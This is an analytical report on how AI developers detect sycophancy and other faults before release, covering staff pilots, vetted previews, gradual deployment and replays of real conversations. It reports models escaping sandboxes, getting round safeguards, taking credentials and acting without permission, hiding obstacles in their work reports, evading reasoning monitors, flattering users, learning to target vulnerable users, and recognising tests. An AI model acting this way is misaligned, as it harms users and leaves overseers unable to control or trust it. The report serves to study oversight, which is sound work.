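OpenAI promised that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to spot checks, run an opt-in alpha phase "in some cases", and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI introduced the sycophancy evaluations with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052 on a fixed set of messages, where lower is better. More importantly, OpenAI measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests, so the trial could now detect the fault that the previous one had rewarded. Sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

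OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the tests used the same kind of scoring, part of the improvement could reflect GPT-5 having learned which behaviours the scoring penalises, and the results would omit any form of flattery that the scoring doesn't detect.

Later reviews covered more of the harm. With GPT-5.1, OpenAI added emotional reliance and signs of delusion, psychosis or mania to its standard checks before deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes tests that use long conversations with simulated users about mental health and check every reply, not just the last. OpenAI also reviewed safety during online experiments and saw no increase in undesirable replies on these subjects. But the card's safety section has no separate score for sycophancy, so outsiders can't compare the model with the GPT-5 figures.

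There is less evidence that a model's personality can now stop a launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that the model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. These rules change what can block a model, but OpenAI introduced them to control a powerful autonomous agent. There appears to be no public example of OpenAI holding back a model because it was too flattering.

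The alpha phase is even harder to find. TestingCatalog reported that some users briefly saw an "alpha models" section in ChatGPT's menu, but it contained experimental agents, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced an opt-in trial for a change of personality. The company has become more open about updates. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model in May 2026, OpenAI described the changes to its style, down to the number of emoji, and let paying users keep the old model for three months.

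OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, and newer models seem safer. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, mentions two outside studies. One found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the other found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. The article also reports at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o.

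ChatGPT may still flatter users to some extent. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT in separate conversations that social media had made people happier and that it had made them lonelier. ChatGPT agreed with only part of the first claim but "broadly" with the second, so its answer shifted somewhat towards whatever she had just told it. The answers could also differ because ChatGPT rates the second claim as closer to the truth, and an informal test can't show which explanation is right.

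### How much should users' preferences count?

People usually know what they want from a product, and a few designers shouldn't overrule thousands of users just because the designers dislike its tone. The preference for a warmer model also lasted. When GPT-5 was less validating, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because it shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

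Flattery interferes with the judgement that a rating is supposed to record. A user who follows a chatbot's recipe can tell whether the cake rose, but one whom it has just convinced that they were right in a quarrel will find it hard to notice that its advice was poor.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found signs of this in real users' ratings of Claude. Conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had already been distorted, but it stayed above average when the distortion was in the user's beliefs about reality. Ratings can therefore reveal some kinds of harm once people have felt the consequences, but people who still believe something false have no reason to complain. A short A/B test may also end before the consequences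 arrive.

Averages hide harm to a minority even when those people complain. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 people would include about 70 of them. If each participant gave one rating, and all 70 switched from thumbs up to thumbs down, the approval rate would fall by 0.07 percentage points. With an approval rate near 80 per cent, chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.13 points. Some mental health professionals think the group at risk is much larger, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking. But a larger group would lower the approval rate only if its members disliked what the model was doing to them.

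Training on approval could even teach a model to single these people out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users who talked to it as they would to a therapist. Some of these users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug abuse, and rewarded the model for giving it. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy.

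The simulation made this fairly easy, because the background information about the vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or overdependent. Real people give less obvious clues, and nobody has shown that GPT-4o learned to target anyone. The result is still a reason not to rely entirely on average sycophancy scores, including the ones OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.

Users' approval is good evidence about whether a model is pleasant and easy to use, so it deserved some weight in OpenAI's decision. But it was weak evidence against the Model Behavior team's worry, because users were likely to approve of a flattering model. OpenAI could have settled much of the disagreement by checking a random sample of replies from the trial for flattery, as it did for GPT-5 a few months later.

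## When has limited deployment caught bad behaviour in time?

Limited deployment has worked best inside the companies that build the models. Staff give a new model real work, and the company can record what it does and stop the trial with a single decision. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic described serious faults found this way before public release. But these were faults in how a model behaves when it works alone, so they are only indirect evidence about hostile or flattering personas.

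### Faults that came out in staff use

OpenAI built a model to work alone for very long periods, and it had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. Earlier models gave up when they met a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around it. In one incident, OpenAI told the model to post its results only in an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for public submission. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, then published the results on a public website. In another incident, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and worked around a safeguard that had blocked its first attempt.

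OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, so it trained the model to retain them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the model's whole course of work and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. The older controls had checked one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. When it reran some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

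This pilot met the conditions that the Indian trial of Sydney did not. Staff gave the model long tasks, so the behaviour had time to occur. OpenAI was monitoring the work, and a model ignoring its instructions was clearly a fault. People with the authority to stop the trial did so. OpenAI then tested the corrected system on staff again before expanding access further.

The evidence is still less clear-cut than OpenAI's summary suggests. The incident with the public website happened during an internal evaluation, so the bad behaviour wasn't caught through ordinary staff use alone. OpenAI didn't say how many people used the model, for how long, or how often it misbehaved. Although the company quickly closed the public posting, other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The leak seems to have been harmless, but it shows that a pilot can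 catch a fault before wide release but too late to prevent the first damage.

The model also made detection easier. In the incident with the private solutions, it wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was getting around a safeguard. A monitor that relies on such disclosures will be less useful with a model that hides what it is doing.

Anthropic had a similar experience with Claude Mythos Preview, the model it later gave to selected organisations for finding software vulnerabilities. According to the model's published safety report, *System Card* (2026), early signs of strong capabilities worried the company enough to hold a 24-hour review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before. The review was meant to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February.

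Early internal versions nevertheless took a few actions that Anthropic considered problematic, and internal use exposed weaknesses in the company's safety processes. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions. Anthropic said the final model was greatly improved, but that reckless and deceptive behaviour did not seem to have disappeared completely. If most of the incidents came after 24 February, which seems likely but isn't certain, weeks of real work revealed problems that a day of checks had missed.

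### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before it had any outside users. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026 but dropped the release after internal testing found faults, as Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relaying the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users about its work (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that the model was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done and sometimes acted without permission.

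OpenAI may have learned some of this from staff using the model for ordinary work, but the public accounts credit testing. They also suggest that a trial with customers might have badly misled the company. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, and users would probably have welcomed a model that finished more of their work. If its reports left out the steps it shouldn't have taken, many users would never have known about them. An A/B test could have favoured it for much the same reason that one favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o.

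A sister model, GPT-6.1 Terra, went on sale in October. OpenAI says it is more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra, to stay within scope and admit what it couldn't do (Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026)). On 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra to replace the model it had scrapped (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). Before letting more staff use GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour, strengthened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them (Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026)).

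Even so, the GPT-6.2 models have a fault that resembles one of those that blocked GPT-6.1 Astra. Both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, according to passages of OpenAI's safety report quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI found and disclosed the problem but released the models anyway, and it is investigating the cause. The omissions may be much milder than those of GPT-6.1 Astra, but without a published comparison, outsiders can't judge whether the standard that blocked that model would also have blocked the GPT-6.2 models.

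GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which is a reason to rely less on tests and more on real use. But in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which makes real use harder to supervise. If OpenAI repeated its staff trial with GPT-6.2 Astra, the trial might therefore catch less, even if this model misbehaved just as often.

### What the vetted previews were for

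In the three best-known vetted previews of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google restricted access mainly because they or the US government feared that attackers would use the models to break into computer systems. Concerns about the models' character had little to do with the decision.

Claude Mythos Preview had the longest of the three limited deployments. Participating organisations could use it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, had found 2,000 bugs and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. A bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

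The partners also reported that the model made vulnerabilities so easy to find that people couldn't verify and repair them fast enough, and some maintainers of free software asked Anthropic to slow down. The update doesn't mention how the model treated the people using it. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the software of any of these organisations could be catastrophic. That is a good reason to give them the model, but it also means they are a poor sample of the public.

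Anthropic also followed Mythos Preview with a different model for the public, Claude Fable 5, which had new safeguards. Even a thorough check of Mythos Preview's character would have needed repeating on Fable 5.

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the US government's request, and Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology, had reportedly asked for access too. OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks and said it would keep testing with its partners in the meantime. The preview therefore gave officials time to examine the model, regardless of what the partners learned.

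Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September to a very limited group working on cyber defence, and planned to expand access once satisfied that the model was robust enough (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). It vetted organisations through its Fairwind programme and allowed only approved teams to use the model, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Two weeks later, Google opened Argon to paying developers and subscribers. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports Google's results by then, including a rise of more than 35 per cent in code submitted by AI agents inside the company and a fall of nearly a third in changes that engineers had to undo. The article mentions no faults that testers found.

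*Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google promised ordinary subscribers better writing, with fewer clichés, less repetition and more direct answers. Google had offered the security teams something different, and people looking for software flaws had little reason to examine these changes in the model's manner.

### Could a security team meet a persona fault?

A security team could encounter some kinds of problematic persona. An engineer who gives a model a long task may find that it goes beyond its instructions or reports abandoned work as finished. Such reckless or dishonest behaviour amounts to a persona if it is consistent enough, and professionals are well placed to notice it because they can check the work.

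Checking a model's work could even reveal a tendency to exaggerate. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan free software, and reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, examined 1,752 vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real, but only 62 per cent deserved the rating. The model may simply have misjudged their severity, or it may tend to make its discoveries sound more important than they are. Either way, the reviewers could check its claims against a standard outside the conversation, which someone asking a chatbot about a quarrel usually can't do.

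A hostile or romantic persona is much less likely to appear in a pilot limited to technical work, since the models that Lu and colleagues tested drifted far in personal conversations but hardly at all in coding. In the Mythos preview, a partner's employee who told the model about a divorce would have broken the terms of access. Adding another 1,000 companies would have uncovered far more vulnerabilities, but perhaps no users who talked to the model because they were lonely.

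A limited pilot might catch sycophancy in some uses and miss it in others. An engineer might notice if the model agreed with a plainly wrong diagnosis of a bug, because the program would still be broken. But the same model could behave well in technical work and still tell people that their partners were to blame for everything.

In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called tests of ordinary conversation, including those on users' wellbeing and political bias, "less relevant" because so few people would have the model, but published them in an appendix anyway. It also added a new section of striking replies collected by staff, because the subtler parts of a model's character are hard to capture in formal tests. So the best evidence about the model's persona probably came from Anthropic's own employees, who could talk to it about anything. But they are unusual users, because they know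 what a language model is and expect it to behave oddly, and few of them are likely to mistake it for a friend.

The previews were designed to control a dangerous capability, and they could still succeed at that without showing how the model would treat a distressed teenager. A preview that reveals no problems therefore does not mean that the persona is free of them.

### The argument for releasing gradually

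OpenAI's report on the long-running model is also an argument for iterative deployment, which means releasing a model in stages and correcting it between them. The argument is that test conditions never match real use exactly and no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some faults will appear only when people use the model, as Scott and Parakhin of Microsoft said of Sydney's. Since every model must have its first real users, it is better to start with a few, watch closely, and keep the ability to stop. The developer can then turn what went wrong into new tests before letting in more people.

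Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000. Releasing the model to 10 million people at once would harm about 1,000 of them. Starting with 100,000 people would harm about ten, and if the developer noticed and fixed the fault at that stage, the other 990 would be safe. If the developer had a 50% chance of catching it then, the expected number of people harmed would be about 505. With a 5% chance, it would be about 950, close to the 1,000 harmed by releasing to everyone at once.

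The argument therefore holds only if the developer notices the fault, and the trials of Sydney and GPT-4o failed on this point. The first users must also be similar enough to later ones to encounter the same faults, and the pilot must last long enough, since a two-week preview can't reveal an unhealthy attachment that takes two months to form.

The practice goes back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it was worried about misuse, such as the mass production of fake news. In its report on the release, the company said it had found people discussing misuse on the public forums it monitored, but no direct misuse there. This was useful evidence about what people were doing with the smaller versions, but weaker evidence about the largest, just as a clean pilot of one model is weak evidence about a different model.

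### Who bears the harm?

GPT-2 also illustrates one of the main objections, that some releases can't be undone. OpenAI published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model, in stages. It could withhold later stages but couldn't take back weights that people had already downloaded. The flattering GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could withdraw it within days. Gradual release is much safer when the developer keeps that kind of control. If the developer plans to publish the weights, a pilot has to find the fault beforehand, because a later correction reaches only the people who choose to update.

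Another objection is that users bear the harm from which the developer learns. In the example above, ten people are seriously hurt even when everything works. Staff and partner organisations know that they are using an unfinished product, and many can judge the risk. Users assigned to a new version in an A/B test usually don't know it is unfinished. The people a persona is most likely to harm may also be the least able to recognise the problem or report it. A defender of gradual release can answer that a sudden release would expose more of these people to the same fault. That is a good answer if the developer has already done all the testing it reasonably could, but not if an easier test, such as the sycophancy evaluation that OpenAI lacked in April 2025, would have found the fault without involving any users.

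The harm can also reach people who aren't users. The Korea Times reports that OpenAI's models accessed four Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. One incident happened in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of it only in September, through an email to a public mailbox. That same summer, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. These incidents happened during tests and training runs, not pilots, but they are evidence that a model can affect outsiders even while its developer is using it only internally. OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg reported in November that it had resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

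Restricting a model also has drawbacks. OpenAI accepted the government's request over GPT-5.6 but said such a process shouldn't become the norm, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people defending computer systems. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but its point about defenders is hard to dismiss, given how many vulnerabilities Anthropic's partners found in a month. The drawbacks are probably smaller for persona faults, because delaying a chatbot with a warmer manner by a few weeks doesn't leave anyone's software exposed.

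### Why the known cases give no success rate

We can't tell from the public record how often pilots catch a problematic persona before wide release, because the recorded cases are not a fair sample.

When a pilot catches a fault, the developer can fix it and say nothing, since no customer has seen the problem and announcing it invites bad publicity. OpenAI did publish its account of the long-running model, but by then it had a solution to describe and a policy to defend. CBS News notes that the Wall Street Journal was the first to report the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, and it isn't clear how much OpenAI would otherwise have revealed. When a pilot misses a fault, millions of people may encounter it, some of whom post screenshots.

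Suppose developers run 100 pilots of models with a serious persona fault, and 80 of the pilots catch it. If developers publish only four of the 80 catches, and the public discovers 18 of the 20 misses, pilots will seem to work about 18 per cent of the time instead of 80 per cent.

The record can also overstate how often pilots succeed. Suppose only 20 of the 100 pilots catch the fault, and developers publish half of those cases. If the faults are subtle, such as a tendency to encourage dependence, the public might identify only eight of the 80 misses. The record would then contain ten successes and eight failures, an apparent success rate of 56 per cent when the true rate is 20. The record is more likely to understate success for hostile personas, since insults like Sydney's are easy to recognise, and to overstate it for flatterers, whose users may never realise that anything went wrong.

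Developers usually filter even the feedback they publish. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5, it included what it called "a selection" of comments from customers with early access. This is normal in a product announcement, so complaints are unlikely to appear there.

Developers may not know about every incident. After Anthropic found that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, records that its first search had missed turned up in August 2026. They revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which a second scan examined. Anthropic was looking for signs that a model had reached the internet, which are relatively concrete, yet one case had gone unnoticed in its files for about seven months. Subtle manipulation would be harder to search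 for, because it leaves no marker as specific as a web address.

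## Can replaying real conversations do the work of a pilot?

A developer that already runs a chatbot can test a new model on its large store of real conversations before anyone uses the model. In June 2026, OpenAI published a method for this, called deployment simulation, in a study by Williams and colleagues. Like a live pilot, the method tests the model on messages that real people wrote for their own purposes, but it doesn't expose those people to an untested persona.

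### How deployment simulation works

The developer starts with recent conversations between users and its current model. It picks user messages at random and cuts off each conversation after the chosen message. The new model, known as the candidate, then writes the next reply. For example, suppose someone spent six turns working on a funeral speech with the current model, and the developer picks their fourth message. The candidate receives the first three exchanges and the fourth message, then writes its own reply.

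An automated audit then searches the candidate's replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any new kinds the audit finds to its list and writes instructions for a grader, another language model that labels each reply. Once those instructions are final, the share of replies the grader flags becomes the forecast. If the grader flags 12 replies in 100,000 for encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot, the developer expects about the same rate after release.

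After the candidate has been in public use for a while, the developer runs the same graders on real conversations with it and compares the fault rate with the rate predicted by the replay. An ordinary test score doesn't allow this check because it doesn't predict how often users will encounter the fault.

### Checking the forecasts against real use

The study covered four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. It used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content, invented facts and false claims about using a tool.

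The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

The simplest test was to predict whether each fault would become more or less common. The team compared the replay with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a fault's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the challenging prompts.

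Those percentages stand for 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in one category, extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the prompts predicted no change and were marked wrong. Without extremism, the replay's lead shrinks to 9 against 7 out of 10. But the replay correctly predicted all three changes in extremism, which the challenging prompts couldn't detect because every model passed them.

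Forecasting the exact rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, the worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The team forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

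The team also compared its forecasts with the assumption that every fault would stay as common as it was in the previous model. The replay forecasts were closer to the real rate for 11 of the 20 faults, but no better on average. They were closer for 8 of the 11 faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer can't be sure beforehand that the new model will.

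To find out why the forecasts were wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, so any difference from real use had to come from the simulation. These differences accounted for most of the biggest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation differed from real use mainly because they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since corrected.

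Calculator hacking was also the method's main success. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's audit of replayed conversations would have found it before that release. The conversations came from an older model that didn't have the fault, so a replay can reveal behaviour absent from the original records. But this was one fairly common fault, found in retrospect, and the researchers call the result limited evidence.

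Replaying real conversations can't be relied on to find rare faults. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service handling a million messages a day would produce about five cases daily. Faults that nobody has thought of must be more common still to be found, because auditors have to notice them first. When the team audited GPT-5.4's real conversations, it assumed it would catch any new fault that occurred at least ten times in 700,000, so it could rule out only new faults more common than about 1 in 35,000.

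### Evaluation awareness

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will treat users. Researchers at OpenAI study a broader habit they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor its work. They followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training meant to improve its abilities, using alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although this stage of training included no such tests.

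Traditional tests are easy to recognise because they contain exam-style questions or ask for a file with a name like "solution.py". A real conversation usually has none of these signs, and a replay preserves it word for word.

Williams and colleagues measured the difference with GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model read complete conversations and judge whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any thoughts about grading or oversight.

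| Setting | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 98.9–100% | 0–26.8% | 0.84–76.0% |

GPT-5.2 mistook 5 per cent of real conversations for tests. Most of these mistakes were reasonable, since in many of the conversations users were informally testing what the model could do or wanted help with schoolwork.

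The experiment tested the method under slightly easier conditions than a real launch, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. A candidate model normally continues conversations containing another model's replies, and a sufficiently perceptive one might notice. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra contains a hint of this. In a replay of coding tasks from inside the company, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original records. Other models had produced those records, so Astra may have noticed the simulation or may simply think about tests more often. It still showed this awareness far less often in the replay than in tests by Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in models, where the figure was between 41 and 51 per cent depending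 on how long Astra reasoned.

All these measurements except the first column of the table depend on what a model writes down. In one test that the metagaming researchers used, o3's written metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between a late stage of training and release. The researchers don't know whether the model had stopped thinking this way or had only stopped writing it down.

### How far can outsiders get?

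ChatGPT's logs are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the study. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who work at OpenAI, tested whether WildChat, a public collection of conversations, could replace those logs. WildChat's contributors got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 faults in the new replies with the rates in real use.

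Ninety-five per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but some faults were 10,000 times more common than others, so the forecasts still distinguished common faults from rare ones. In the main study, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat conversations also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given fault 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared at about its real rate in these replays, even though the conversations were two to three years old.

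Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. For faults that involve misleading the user or misusing tools, removing the reasoning raised Sheahan and Carroll's average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. WildChat users rarely gave the model long tasks or tools, and the dataset was much worse at predicting faults connected with them. It is also poor material for studying personas that emerge slowly, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3 per cent were a single greeting.

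Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their private logs. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 Thinking flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented conversations of many turns. Those 11 models ranked in almost the same order on both tests.

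This agreement is surprising, because Petri looks for serious misconduct such as deception and resistance to oversight, while most WildChat users wanted ordinary help. A model's behaviour in ordinary chats may broadly indicate how safe it is. Or, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest, Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on everyday faults such as invented facts, in which case the agreement is little evidence about the rare, serious ones. They also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Regrading with o3 gave nearly the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check doesn't rule out the bias.

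An outsider who wants to use replay instead of a pilot has a more basic problem. The candidate model isn't public yet, so they can't run it unless the developer gives them access.

### Replaying work that involves tools

Limited deployment succeeded most clearly when staff gave models long tasks, and these conversations are the hardest to replay. A coding agent may read files, run commands and contact other systems hundreds of times in one task. By the time of the replay, those files have changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems would also risk the damage the developer is trying to forecast.

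Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of how the tools had responded in other tasks, and read-only access to network services. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI's own staff. Another model then tried to pick the real version of each task from a pair of real and simulated versions. It chose the simulation 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5 per cent when it had them all, almost the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

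OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. In one of the flagged attempts, a user had asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking. A staff trial might have exposed the same overreach, but it would have happened on a real system. The simulation was a little less convincing this time, since the judge took it for the real version in 42.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI also regards the result mainly as evidence about its internal use, which differs from how customers use its models.

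### Would a replay reveal a persona?

A replay should work well for a persona that shows in almost any single reply. Millions of old ChatGPT conversations are bound to include many in which people ask for an opinion of their business plan or poetry. If OpenAI had run the flattering GPT-4o on those messages in April 2025 and compared its answers with the previous model's, the difference would probably have been plain, and finding it would not have depended on whether users enjoyed the flattery. But someone would have had to tell the grader to look for sycophancy, which isn't one of the study's 20 categories. Hostility towards the user has no category of its own either. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's behaviour in use, which is reasonable but untested for these two.

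Four of the categories do come close to a persona, and the appendix to the study gives their rates for GPT-5.4.

| Fault (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

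All four forecasts were too low, and in each case the previous model's rate was closer to the actual rate. For emotional reliance, the replay predicted a slight decrease, but the real rate more than doubled, so a developer worried about unhealthy attachment would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Four categories are too few to show that replays are generally bad at predicting persona problems, and harassment includes abusive text about anyone, so it doesn't specifically measure how the model treats its user.

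One reason to expect such errors, though it is an inference, is that every earlier reply in a replayed conversation comes from the old model. If the candidate is slightly warmer than its predecessor, that warmth could grow from reply to reply in real use. In a replay, the candidate writes only one reply, say at turn 20 of a conversation that the old model has kept businesslike. Drift that depends on the candidate's own earlier replies cannot build up, and the user never reacts to the new persona.

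Replays can also make a candidate model look worse than it would in real use. If the old model had been quarrelling with the user for ten turns, the candidate may continue the quarrel even if it would never have started it. *DelusionEval* has the same weakness.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that simulating one reply may miss how users and models adapt to each other. They say that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures. They did not measure persona drift directly.

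However, in one relevant comparison, they had GPT-5.4 write replies both in GPT-5.2's old conversations and in its own real ones. In its own conversations, GPT-5.4 had written the earlier replies, and users had already responded to them. The difference between the two sets therefore includes any drift caused by GPT-5.4's own words and any change in users' behaviour, along with changes in what people were asking about. For the 20 faults, this difference was never more than a factor of about 2.5. So the old model's words didn't ruin the forecasts, at least for these two closely related models. They also can't fully explain why the forecast of emotional reliance was wrong by a factor of three.

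An average over all conversations can easily hide drift in the long ones, though. Suppose a fault normally occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, but the candidate model's own earlier words make it four times as common in long conversations. If those conversations supply 1 per cent of all replies, the overall rate rises only from 10 to 10.3. A replay that missed the effect entirely would still look accurate overall, even though it underestimated the rate in long conversations by a factor of four.

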